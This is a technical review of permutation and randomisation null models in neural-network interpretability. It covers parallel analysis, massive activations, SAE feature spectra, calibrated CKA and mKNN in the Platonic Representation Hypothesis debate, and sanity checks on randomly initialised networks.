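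The deterministic version uses random matrix theory instead of shuffling. It measures the variance of each column, puts these variances into the generalised Marchenko-Pastur law and uses the resulting upper edge as the threshold. It gave nearly the same counts as shuffling in simulations with one component and ran 10 to 15 times faster. On its own, it doesn't prevent masking, because the measured variances include the contribution of the strong components.

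Random sign flips, which Hong, Sheng and Dobriban proposed in 2020, address a different weakness of column shuffling, which spreads the large values of an unusually noisy row over all the rows. Sign flips keep each entry in place and give it a random plus or minus sign, so a noisy row stays noisy in the null. This could be useful for activations, which are much larger for some tokens than for others. The method requires noise that is symmetric around zero. Sign flips leave every squared entry unchanged, so in the example with the 90% component the edge would still be at least 2.25.

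### Heavy tails and mixtures of weak and strong components

Jha (2026) argues in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* that these repairs still fail in conditions common in real data. Jha simulated 2,000-by-400 matrices with 12 or 24 real components, some six times as strong as others. The noise was either normal or followed a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, which produces more extreme values.

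Ordinary parallel analysis never found the right number of components in any of the 16 settings with mixed strengths. The deterministic version was right in 79% to 100% of runs when the noise was normal, and in none when it was heavy-tailed. With deflation added, it was right in 52% to 99% of runs with normal noise and at most 2% with heavy-tailed noise.

The failure under heavy tails shows how slowly the formulas can converge. The tails of this t-distribution are light enough for the noise to have a finite edge in the limit, but 2,000 rows are evidently too few to rely on that limit. With the same heavy tails, ordinary shuffling found 12 or 24 components almost every time when all the components were equally strong and far above the noise. The shuffled matrix contains the actual extreme values, so its threshold allows for them.

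Jha also says that the deterministic methods still suffer from shadowing, but the evidence for this is weaker. They did well in the simulations on mixed strengths with normal noise. This is puzzling, because Dobriban and Owen found that the deterministic version without deflation is as prone to shadowing as ordinary parallel analysis. The programs may differ in some way that isn't described. Sign flips scored close to zero even on strong, equal components in normal noise, where ordinary shuffling was right every time, so a problem with the implementation seems more likely than a failure of the method.

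Jha's remedy is to first replace every value by its rank within its column. The largest of 2,000 values becomes 2,000 whether it was slightly or enormously larger than the next. This version was right in at least 92% of runs in 12 of the 16 mixed settings. It was never right in the other four, which all had 24 components and used the same one of Jha's two methods for generating data. The theory also requires continuous values without ties, so it can't be applied directly to SAE activations, nearly all of which are exactly zero.

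### Massive activations

Masking can easily occur in language models. A few dimensions take enormous values, called massive activations, on a few tokens, often the first token of a text. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the share of variance along the first principal component in the middle layers of ten models. It was 70% in Gemma-2-9B, 97% in GPT-2 and 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

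They study sparse autoencoders and don't test parallel analysis, so we can only infer whether massive activations mask other components. For activations in their original units, masking seems almost certain. Suppose the same massive activations give two dimensions variances of 10,000 and 5,000, while all the others have variances near 1. The largest real eigenvalue is about 15,000. Shuffling removes the correlation between the two dimensions, so the two largest null eigenvalues are about 10,000 and 5,000. The first component passes, but the second would have to exceed about 5,000, so the count stops at one however much structure the other dimensions contain.

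If the researcher first rescales every column to variance 1, how much the dominant direction masks depends on how widely it is spread across the columns. If it involves only those two columns, it produces an eigenvalue of about 2 and masks almost nothing. If it accounted for 99.9% of the variance in every column, the shuffled edge would be 1,000 times too high. Delisle and Tan report the share of total variance, which doesn't determine where a particular model lies between these extremes.

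They did find the same factor in a measure researchers use to judge SAEs, the share of variance that an SAE fails to reconstruct. Because an SAE reconstructs the dominant direction almost perfectly, the reported error understates the error in all other directions by a factor of about 1/(1 − w), which is also the factor by which masking raises the shuffled edge. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained.

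Delisle and Tan propose a remedy that amounts to deflation. They remove the first component from the activations, train the SAE on the rest and add the component back to the output. This made the features more reproducible. In the affected models, between 4% and 39.5% of the 50 most important features reappeared when they retrained the original SAE from a different random start, compared with 73% to 99.5% after the change.

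A simpler precaution is to leave out the first token of each text. This reduced the first component's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only to 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Anyone counting components in a language model should probably check this share and remove the dominant direction before shuffling.

### Spectra of features and their co-activation

Published work on the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) has used looser versions of parallel analysis. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on DINOv2, a network that learned from unlabelled images. The SAE has 32,000 features and uses eight of them for each small patch of an image. To build a co-activation matrix, the researchers multiplied the activations of every pair of features and summed the products over all patches. If the features formed a few separate modules, the matrix's spectrum should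 show a few large eigenvalues followed by a gap.

Fel and colleagues compared this spectrum with those of two artificial matrices. One contained random numbers, with the same diagonal, overall size and proportion of zeros as the real matrix. The other was the real matrix with its off-diagonal entries shuffled. The real spectrum decayed smoothly, without a gap, and lay between the two. They conclude that the features activate together in many overlapping patterns and don't form clear clusters. They show the comparison as a plot and give no p-values.

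The absence of a gap is reasonable evidence against a few large modules. The comparison with the shuffled matrix is harder to interpret, because the shuffling permuted the entries of the co-activation matrix rather than the activations. A feature that is active almost everywhere has large entries throughout its row, and this SAE has three such features, which encode position in the image. Shuffling scatters those entries over the whole matrix, so the real and shuffled spectra would differ even if all the features were active independently.

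Shuffling matrix entries can also set the threshold too low. With 400 samples of 100 independent standardised columns, the upper edge of the covariance matrix's spectrum is 2.25. Shuffling the off-diagonal entries lowers the edge to about 2.0, so the largest eigenvalues of pure noise would exceed the threshold. This gap is negligible for the hundreds of millions of patches in the DINOv2 study, but it would matter in a small study. Permuting each feature's activations separately, as in parallel analysis, avoids both problems.

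Fel and colleagues also took the 100 features most important for a task, such as estimating depth, and compared the spectrum of their directions with that of 100 features drawn at random from the same dictionary. The spectra of the task features decayed much faster, which suggests that each task relies on a small subspace. Random subsets are a more demanding null than random vectors because they keep the dictionary's overall shape. But choosing features for their alignment with the same task would by itself produce some of this concentration.

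*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025; first circulated in 2024) treated the directions of SAE features in the language model Gemma-2-2b as a cloud of points. It compared this cloud with an isotropic Gaussian cloud, which has the same variance in every direction. The eigenvalues of the real cloud followed a power law, which was steepest in the middle layers.

Sampling error alone can't explain such a spectrum. For about 16,000 isotropic points in the model's 2,304 dimensions, the Marchenko-Pastur law puts every eigenvalue between 0.39 and 1.89 times the average. But this comparison tests only whether the cloud is isotropic, and we should expect that it isn't. As Fel and colleagues suggest for their own dictionary, an SAE that must reconstruct activations will place more features where the activations vary most. A Gaussian cloud with the same unequal variances would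 have the same spectrum, so the power law isn't evidence of clusters or any finer arrangement.

Li and colleagues tested for clusters separately. They recorded which features were active in the same blocks of 256 tokens across 50,000 documents and grouped the features by how often they occurred together. They also grouped the features by how similar their directions were. The agreement between the two groupings was 954 standard deviations higher than after random relabelling. A classifier also predicted a feature's co-occurrence group 74 standard deviations better from the feature's direction than from a random direction.

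These figures rule out chance, but they don't measure the strength of the relationship, because the spread of a null distribution shrinks as the number of features grows. Fel and colleagues later examined the same relationship in DINOv2. They found a correlation of 0.28 between how often two features are active together and how similar their directions are, which is statistically significant but explains only 8% of the variation. The two studies used different models and measures, so their results don't contradict each other, but the later result is a good reason not to treat 954 standard deviations as a strong effect.

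### Clusterability against shuffled weights

The same approach works for weights if we treat the network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and the absolute size of each weight as the strength of a connection. Spectral clustering uses the eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the graph to divide the neurons into groups with strong connections inside and weak ones between. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) measured how cleanly trained networks divide this way. They were typically more clusterable than randomly initialised networks, and often more clusterable than networks with the same weights in shuffled positions. The comparison with shuffled weights is more informative, because training changes the distribution of weight sizes as well as their arrangement.

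A null is needed here because clustering algorithms return groups whether or not any exist. Humphries, Caballero and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Spectral estimation for detecting low-dimensional structure in networks using arbitrary null models*, using artificial graphs of 400 nodes with either four planted groups or none. Two standard algorithms always found groups, even in the graphs that had none.

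Their alternative closely resembles parallel analysis. They generate many random graphs from a null model, subtract the model's average graph from each and record the largest eigenvalues. They then subtract the same average from the real graph and count how many of its eigenvalues exceed that range. The result depended heavily on the null model. Both models they tried were random graphs based on how strongly each node connects to the rest. The method correctly found no groups where there were none when the model also reproduced the sparseness of the real connections, but it found groups in every graph when the model didn't.

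Humphries and colleagues studied social, biological and other real-world graphs, but the same difficulty arises in artificial neural networks. Shuffling the weights within a layer evens out the differences between strongly and weakly connected neurons, so a trained network with no modules could still beat that null because a few neurons dominate it. *Detecting Modularity in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), by Hod, Casper and colleagues, including several researchers from the earlier 2021 study, instead tested whether the groups matter to the network's performance and whether the neurons in a group respond to similar features of the input.

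## Shuffling the pairing between two networks: the dispute over converging representations

Column shuffling tests whether the dimensions inside one network vary together. To test whether two networks represent the same inputs in similar ways, researchers can instead permute the rows of one network's activation matrix and leave the other matrix as it is. A vision model's activations for a photograph of a bridge might then be paired with a language model's activations for a caption about a football match. Each matrix keeps its spectrum, its outliers and the correlations between its columns, and only the pairing becomes random.

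This null is central to a dispute about whether neural networks are converging on a common way of representing the world. Two groups have applied it to almost the same models and disagree about what converges. A third argues that applying it to the best-matching layers can erase evidence of convergence.

### The Platonic hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall. Here the shadows are images and text, and a good enough model of either would recover the same underlying world.

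Huh and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, and that a larger model is more likely to find the best of them. They prove a result for an idealised world in which images and text both record every event without losing information. In that world, a certain class of learners assigns the same similarity to any two events, up to a constant, whether they learn from images or text.

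For evidence, they gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the images' captions to language models, then compared the activations. The better a language model predicted text, the more its representation of the captions resembled the vision models' representation of the images. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks had more similar representations.

The highest similarity between a vision model and a language model was 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether this score reflects poor agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise. The answer depends partly on what unrelated networks would score.

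### Two measures of similarity

The 0.16 is a mutual k-nearest neighbours (mKNN) score. For each input, the researcher finds the k other inputs with the most similar activations in one network, does the same in the other network, and computes the share of neighbours the two lists have in common. The score is the average of this share over all inputs. Huh and colleagues used k = 10, so 0.16 means that an image's ten nearest neighbours and its caption's ten nearest neighbours have 1.6 members in common on average.

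Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the whole arrangement of inputs instead of only the close neighbours. Let X and Y be the activation matrices of the two networks, with n rows each and d_x and d_y columns, after subtracting each column's mean. Linear CKA is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. Apart from a constant factor, XᵀY contains the covariance of every dimension of one network with every dimension of the other. The numerator is therefore large when the networks vary together, and the denominator scales the score so that identical representations get 1. Rotating either representation leaves the score unchanged.

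Huh and colleagues tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend. They considered CKA too strict for their purpose, because it also requires the networks to match on how similar two unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. With a related measure, the trend became clearer as they restricted the comparison to closer neighbours.

### What unrelated networks score

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that scores like CKA rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. One cause is width, the number of dimensions in a layer.

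Suppose that both matrices contain independent noise with variance 1. The sample covariance between a column of X and a column of Y is zero on average, but it varies from sample to sample with variance 1/(n − 1). Its expected square is therefore also 1/(n − 1). There are d_x × d_y such pairs of columns, so the expected sum of squares is

d_x d_y / (n − 1).

Positive and negative covariances would cancel in a plain sum, but CKA squares them first, so they accumulate. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the baseline of CKA is of the order of d/n and don't give an exact value. For Gaussian noise it is easy to work out. If both networks have width d, the expected denominator on the same scale is d(n + d)/(n − 1), and dividing gives

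CKA ≈ d / (n + d).

With the 1,024 inputs of the Platonic study, this is 0.43 for d = 768 and 0.80 for d = 4,096. Two unrelated wide networks would therefore seem very similar, and more similar than two unrelated narrow ones.

Real activations don't have equal variance in every direction, so these figures overstate the problem. The baseline depends on the effective dimension, which is the square of the sum of the covariance eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. This equals d for isotropic noise and approaches 1 if a single direction carries nearly all the variance. A layer with 4,096 neurons and an effective dimension of 50 has a baseline of only about 0.05. Permutation is a good way to find the baseline because shuffling doesn't change either network's covariance eigenvalues, so the null has the right effective dimension.

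Width still matters in practice. Gröger and colleagues compared the last layers of image models from two families on the same 1,024 images. The score a pair needed in order to beat its shuffled versions rose with the combined width of the two layers (correlation 0.88).

The baseline of mKNN is much lower. After a random permutation, the k neighbours of an input in the second network are a random selection from the other n − 1 inputs. Each of its k neighbours in the first network is among them with probability k/(n − 1), so the expected score is also

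k / (n − 1).

For k = 10 and n = 1,024, the chance level is 0.0098, whatever the width of the networks and the shape of their spectra. The score of 0.16 that Huh and colleagues found is about 16 times that level, though still far from full agreement.

### Null-calibrated scores

A p-value can show that a similarity exceeds chance, but it doesn't put the scores of small and large networks on a common scale. Gröger and colleagues propose a calibrated score to do that.

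1. Compute the similarity s between the two matrices.
2. Permute the rows of one matrix and compute the similarity again. Repeat this K times.
3. Sort all K + 1 scores, including the real one, and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold τ. With K = 500, this is the 476th of 501.
4. Report max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0).

The calibrated score is zero for any similarity that doesn't exceed the threshold and remains 1 for identical representations. Suppose two networks of width 768 have a CKA of 0.54 and two of width 4,096 have a CKA of 0.83. If the thresholds are close to the noise baselines of 0.43 and 0.80, the calibrated scores are 0.11/0.57 = 0.19 and 0.03/0.20 = 0.15. The larger networks look much more alike than the smaller ones on the raw scores, but slightly less alike after calibration. Calibration would hardly change an mKNN of 0.16, because its threshold is only a little above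 0.01.

The method works for any similarity score with a known maximum, and it takes little compute. Permuting the inputs doesn't change the similarities within each network, so each permutation only relabels them. On one older graphics card, 200 permutations took 20 milliseconds for a CKA comparison and 52 milliseconds for mKNN. The guarantee against false positives requires exchangeable inputs, and Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted permutations when the inputs come in groups.

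The number of layers creates another problem. Nobody knows in advance which layer of a language model corresponds to which layer of a vision model, so Huh and colleagues compared every pair of layers and reported the highest score. A 12-layer network and a 32-layer network have 384 pairs, and deeper networks have more. Comparing more pairs raises the highest score that chance alone produces.

Gröger and colleagues deal with this by repeating the whole search on shuffled data. For each shuffle, they apply the same permutation to every layer of the second network, compute all 384 similarities and keep the largest. They then set the threshold from these maxima. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum is not enough, since scores computed that way still rose with depth in their simulations.

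For isotropic noise, the depth effect is small. At n = 1,024 and d = 768, the standard deviation of CKA across permutations is roughly 0.0008, so the best of 384 pairs should exceed the baseline of 0.43 by only 0.002 or 0.003. Baselines vary much more across pairs of real layers because the layers have different effective dimensions, so the largest shuffled score will tend to come from the pair with the highest baseline.

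### Did the trend disappear?

Gröger and colleagues repeated the Platonic study with 12 language models and 17 vision models, for 204 pairs in total. For each measure, they computed the correlation between the similarity of a pair and the ability of its language model. They calculated the measures that take more computation only for the 48 pairs that included a DINOv2 vision model. One of those measures is based on Procrustes distance, the mismatch that remains after rotating one representation to fit the other as closely as possible.

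| Measure | Pairs | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 204 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Linear CKA, DINOv2 only | 48 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Unbiased CKA | 204 | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 48 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, k = 10 | 204 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, k = 100 | 204 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They conclude that the apparent convergence of global structure came largely from width and depth, and that only local neighbourhoods converge. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, who wrote about relations between things. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since networks with the same global structure would also have the same local neighbourhoods. They found the same contrast between CKA and mKNN when they compared language models with models trained on video.

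Huh and colleagues based their main finding on mKNN, which passes the test almost unchanged. The result does weaken the evidence for their theory's prediction that networks agree on how similar any two events are, near or far.

All 204 pairs scored above the permutation null at the 5% level on both CKA and mKNN, most of them with the smallest possible p-value, 1/501. The results therefore don't show that the networks lack common global structure. The disagreement is only about whether similarity grows as models improve.

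A correlation of 0.45 is also doubtful evidence that the trend has disappeared. The 204 pairs contain only 12 language models, each of which appears 17 times, and the correlation is with a quantity that varies only among those 12. If all 204 pairs were independent, the p-value would be about 10⁻¹¹, which would be overwhelming evidence of a trend. For 12 independent observations, the p-value is about 0.14 and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.17 to 0.81, so the data are compatible with either no trend or a strong one. In their conclusion, Gröger and colleagues fairly describe the data as "little evidence" of global convergence, but their statement that the trend disappears is too strong.

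A correlation can be high without the trend being steep, because a small but steady increase is enough to produce one. This may be why Gröger and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 for raw CKA where Huh and colleagues saw only a very weak trend.

### Calibration when the networks really are related

The permutation null describes unrelated networks, but all the networks in this study are related. Subtracting a threshold derived from the null may therefore not make their scores comparable.

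Gröger and colleagues prove that raw scores are not comparable in this situation. They consider two noisy copies of a common signal, constructed so that CKA would be ρ² if the sample were unlimited. If the number of inputs stays fixed while the width grows, the measured CKA approaches 1 for every positive value of ρ. Their theorem doesn't establish what calibration does at ordinary widths, but in this model we can calculate it. The measured score is approximately

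ρ² + (1 − ρ²) × d/(n + d).

If the true value is 0.25, a researcher with 1,024 inputs will measure about 0.57 at width 768 and 0.85 at width 4,096. Subtracting the baseline d/(n + d) and dividing by one minus the baseline gives 0.25 in both cases. Calibration therefore works as intended here, apart from the small difference between the baseline and the 95% threshold.

The correction is less exact when the two networks have different effective dimensions. With 1,024 inputs and effective dimensions of 100 and 1,000, the same kind of calculation gives a calibrated score about 14% below the true value. If larger language models spread their variance over more dimensions while the vision model stays the same, this error could lower calibrated CKA as the language models grow. The effect is modest and probably can't explain most of the lost trend.

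In the experiment on real image models, the threshold rises with width, as it should. But nobody knows how similar those models really are, so the calibrated scores can't be checked against a true value, and the experiment doesn't settle the question.

The search over layers is a more serious concern. Unbiased CKA corrects for the width baseline in its formula, but its correlation with language ability was still 0.65, so width alone can't explain the whole trend. The correlation fell to −0.01 only after Gröger and colleagues subtracted the threshold for the maximum over layers.

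This threshold can hide a real similarity. Suppose we compare two layers of a language model with one layer of a vision model.

| Layer | Real CKA | Threshold from shuffling | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| Last | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Maximum over both | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.03 |

The middle layer is more strongly related to the vision model, but the last layer has a high effective dimension and produces both the largest real score and the largest shuffled score. Calibrating the maximum score gives 0.03 and misses the similarity in the middle layer. This resembles the masking problem in parallel analysis, where one strong component raises the null for all the others. The test still controls false positives, but its score no longer reflects the best match between the networks.

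Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that this can explain the lost trend. They show that the chance level of the maximum grows with effective dimension. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. They could predict this drop from each model's features separately, without any information about how the models relate to each other. When they fixed the layer in advance, halfway through the network or at the end, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign.

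They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. That seems right, although LLaMA-1 comes in only four sizes, and a correlation over four models can easily change sign. Their result weakens the claim that calibration refutes global convergence more than it supports convergence itself. As of early October 2026, Huh and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to any of this work.

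### Relations or distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) accepts the calibration but objects to the comparison between CKA and mKNN, because the measures differ in two ways. CKA covers all pairs of inputs, while mKNN covers only close neighbours. CKA also depends on how similar two inputs are, while mKNN depends only on which inputs are neighbours. If one trend survives calibration and the other does not, either difference could be responsible.

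To test whether networks agree on local distances as well as on neighbors, Gröger and colleagues used a version of CKA in which the similarity of two inputs at distance x is exp(−x²/(2σ²)), so that a small σ restricts the comparison to very close inputs. At σ = 0.1, calibrated similarity was about zero, and for most pairs of networks it did not differ significantly from chance. They inferred that networks agree on which inputs are close to each other but not on how close they are.

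However, this test could easily miss a real agreement on distances. At σ = 0.1, two inputs at distance 1 have a similarity of e⁻⁵⁰, which is effectively zero. If few inputs are much closer than that, each input is similar only to itself, so any two networks score near 1. At σ = 0.5 and above, the pairs did exceed the null, although the trend with model size flattened.

You et al. instead looked for a global measure that, like mKNN, ignores distances. They chose the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length and no loops. For 1,024 inputs, the tree has 1,023 links. Their score is the fraction of links that two networks' trees share. If the pairing is random, a given link appears in the other tree with probability 2/n, or about 0.002, so the chance level is even lower than for mKNN.

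You et al. applied the same calibration, with 500 permutations and the maximum over layers, to 204 pairs drawn from almost the same set of models. The tree overlap was significantly above the null for every pair after correction for the number of tests. The calibrated overlap generally rose with model size, much as mKNN did, and the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the pairs. You et al. conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods to global structure.

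They then added a requirement that the networks agree on distances. Each shared neighbour or link counts in proportion to

exp(−|log a − log b| / t),

where a and b are its lengths in the two networks after scaling, and t is the tolerance. A link that is 10% longer in one network than in the other has a weight of 0.91 at t = 1, 0.39 at t = 0.1 and less than 0.0001 at t = 0.01.

| Tolerance t | Share of calibrated mKNN that remains | Share of calibrated tree overlap that remains |
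|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores had to fall, because a stricter tolerance gives every imperfect match less weight. More importantly, the trend with model size also flattened at both scales. The local and global measures behaved almost identically until the tolerance was extremely strict. At t = 0.0001, 89.7% of pairs still beat the null for neighbours, but only 40.2% did for tree links. The pattern was similar when You and colleagues measured distance along the local shape of the data, and when they compared language models with models that process video. In their view, networks converge much more on relations than on distances, and the difference between local and global structure is secondary.

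The evidence about distances is weaker than it appears in the table. At t = 0.01, a shared link contributes appreciably only if its two lengths agree to within a few per cent, so the score depends on a small number of nearly exact matches. Such a score would be noisy, and its trend would tend to flatten even if distances were slowly converging. The results at t = 0.1 and above are more informative because many links still contribute.

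The global half of the claim also has a problem, because the tree overlap is largely mKNN with k = 1. Every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, since that is the shortest link from the input to any other. One link can do this for at most two inputs, so at least 512 of the 1,023 links in each tree join nearest neighbours. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models are of this kind, which would explain why the two scores are so closely correlated. There were more of the remaining shared links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that their number grows with model size.

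You et al. acknowledge that the links in their tree need not be long and that the tree captures only one kind of global structure. Their objection to the comparison between CKA and mKNN is sound, but they have not yet shown that global relations converge, because most of the agreement they measure is between nearest neighbours.

The meaning of "local" depends on the number of inputs, n. The ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,024 inputs but the closest 0.1% of 10,000. Koepke and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that mKNN collapses on larger sets of inputs unless the number of neighbours, k, grows in proportion, and they infer that the networks share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to the fact that ten neighbours cover shorter distances in a larger set. In their tests, the score stayed nearly stable when k was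 a fixed share of the inputs. Calibration can't correct for this, because the chance level of mKNN is close to zero at both sizes. A score of 0.16 is far above the null, but it can't be interpreted without knowing k and n.

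## The view that the network itself should be randomised

Shuffling destroys a pattern whatever its source, so it can show that a neuron responds to French sentences more than chance allows without showing that the network learned to do so. French and English sentences contain different words, and almost any function of the words preserves some of that difference. The architecture can also produce patterns. Some researchers therefore repeat the whole analysis on a network with random weights. This network has the same architecture and receives the same inputs but has learned nothing, so training can't explain any structure they find in it.

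The case for this null is stronger because random networks have considerable structure. The untrained vision transformer mentioned earlier is one example. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier work in which a randomly initialised network, fitted to a single picture, could remove noise from it or fill in missing parts.

### Saliency maps on networks with random weights

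A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that matter most to a classifier's answer. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the score for "bird" would change if each pixel changed slightly. Adebayo and colleagues randomised the layers of trained image classifiers one after another, starting at the output, and compared each new map with the original. If the map stays the same, it can't explain anything the network learned.

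Gradient maps changed when layers were randomised, as they should. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, gave almost the same map however many layers were random. Its maps also looked much like the output of a classical edge detector, which involves no model or training.

The result for some methods depended on the statistic. Integrated gradients, for example, multiplies each pixel's value by an average gradient. When the researchers ignored the signs of the scores, the maps before and after randomisation remained similar. The outline of the bird was still visible because the pixel values stay in the product even when the gradients are noise. With the signs included, the rank correlation between the maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

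*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended the test to models that locate objects in pictures, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) extended it to a transformer that classifies images. The second study found little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, and took this as a sign that the model really uses the highlighted regions.

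That inference is too strong, because a map of pure noise would also pass. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show this for a common similarity score that contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a small patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If the maps are independent noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. Noisy methods therefore do well on the test whether or not they explain anything.

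Good methods can also do badly on this test. Randomising only the top layers leaves the lower ones intact, so a patch of grass that the lower layers do not respond to remains irrelevant. In networks with skip connections, which carry activations around a layer, Binder and colleagues found that the outputs stayed correlated after they randomised one layer, so a faithful map should stay similar too. They also blurred the regions that each method marked as important and measured the effect on the model's output. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, did better than plain gradients. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's result also depends on the task. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects, only one of which determined the label.

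Randomising the network is therefore a good way to reject methods that ignore the weights, but it does not reliably rank the methods that pass.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the test to language models. They trained SAEs on Pythia, a public family of transformers, with models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Pythia's developers also published the weights from before training, so each trained model can be compared with its exact starting point. Heap and colleagues compared five versions of each model. In the table, an embedding is the vector that represents a token at the network's input, and the unembedding turns the final activations into predictions.

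| Version | Weights | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | The published weights | Everything |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Gaussian noise with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | The architecture and the typical size of the weights in each matrix |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | The same, but with the trained embedding and unembedding | The above, plus the learned vectors for tokens |
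| Step 0 | The weights from which training started | The architecture and the original size of the weights |
| Control | The trained weights, with a new random vector for every occurrence of a token | The learned layers, but no fixed link between a token and its vector |

The SAEs had 64 times as many features as the layer had dimensions, and they used 32 features for each token. To score a feature's interpretability, the researchers gave the language model Llama 3.1 70B some of the texts that most activated the feature and asked for a short explanation. They then gave the same model texts with certain tokens marked, and it used the explanation to decide whether those tokens were the ones that activated the feature. The feature's score is the AUROC of these decisions. The researchers scored a sample of 100 features from each SAE.

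The scores for the random networks were close to those for the trained network, and both were far from the control. This held across model sizes. At some later layers of Pythia-6.9B, the trained network's scores seemed to decline. Common measures of SAE quality, such as explained variance, were also broadly similar for the two kinds of network.

The interpretability score depends much more on each token having a consistent vector than on training. The control scores worst even though it keeps nearly everything the model learned, and the random networks, which keep almost none of it, score about as well as the trained model.

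The score is also insensitive to the quality of the SAE. For Pythia-1B, Heap and colleagues trained deliberately poor SAEs with only twice as many features as dimensions and four active features per token. These SAEs reconstructed the activations much worse, but their features scored about the same.

### Where trained and random networks differ

Similar scores can come from very different features. To measure the difference, Heap and colleagues took the texts that activated each feature most and computed the share pₜ of its total activation that fell on each token t in the vocabulary. The entropy of these shares is

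H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ.

A feature that is active only on the word "papers" has an entropy of 0, while a feature spread evenly over eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. It stayed low in every layer of the random networks, where features mostly responded to one token or a few. For example, a feature from layer 20 of a fully re-randomised Pythia-6.9B was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Llama described the feature as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something, which is wrong but sounds like a concept a language model might have learned.

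Plotting entropy against interpretability clearly separated the trained network from the random ones. In the random networks, features that were active on many different tokens tended to have poor explanations. The trained network also had features with high entropy and high interpretability scores, which responded to many different tokens in a pattern that Llama could describe. Averaging over 100 features hides this group.

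SAE researchers had seen a similar contrast before. A commenter in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, a forum discussion of the study's first version, quotes an experiment from Anthropic's first SAE paper, published in 2023. Anthropic trained an SAE on a one-layer model with random weights and found many single-token features, such as one for "nature". Other features were active in seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts like computer code, and the researchers couldn't find interpretations of them that made much sense. They concluded that training creates richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone.

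Commenters argued that the new result exposes a weakness in the scoring. The explanation "active on this token" is easy to write and check, so any SAE with many single-token features will score well. Their argument seems right, and the entropy results support it.

Heap and colleagues moved towards the same reading. Their main finding barely changed between versions of their paper, but their criticism shifted from SAEs to the metrics. The first version, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (January 2025), suggested that SAEs give limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. The January 2026 version, accepted at ICLR, is titled *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. It says that scores for trained and random transformers are similar "in many settings" and that high average scores don't guarantee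 that an SAE has recovered features the model computes with. It also states that the result does not show that SAEs on trained models fail to find such features.

### Why random networks give interpretable features

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations. The simpler one is that the inputs already have sparse structure and a random network preserves it. Let z be a long list of feature strengths, nearly all zero, and let the columns of a matrix D hold the features' directions. The input to a layer is then

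x = Dz + noise.

If the layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise.

The directions have changed from D to WD, but the strengths z are the same. An SAE can recover them about as well as before, provided W doesn't bring the directions too close together.

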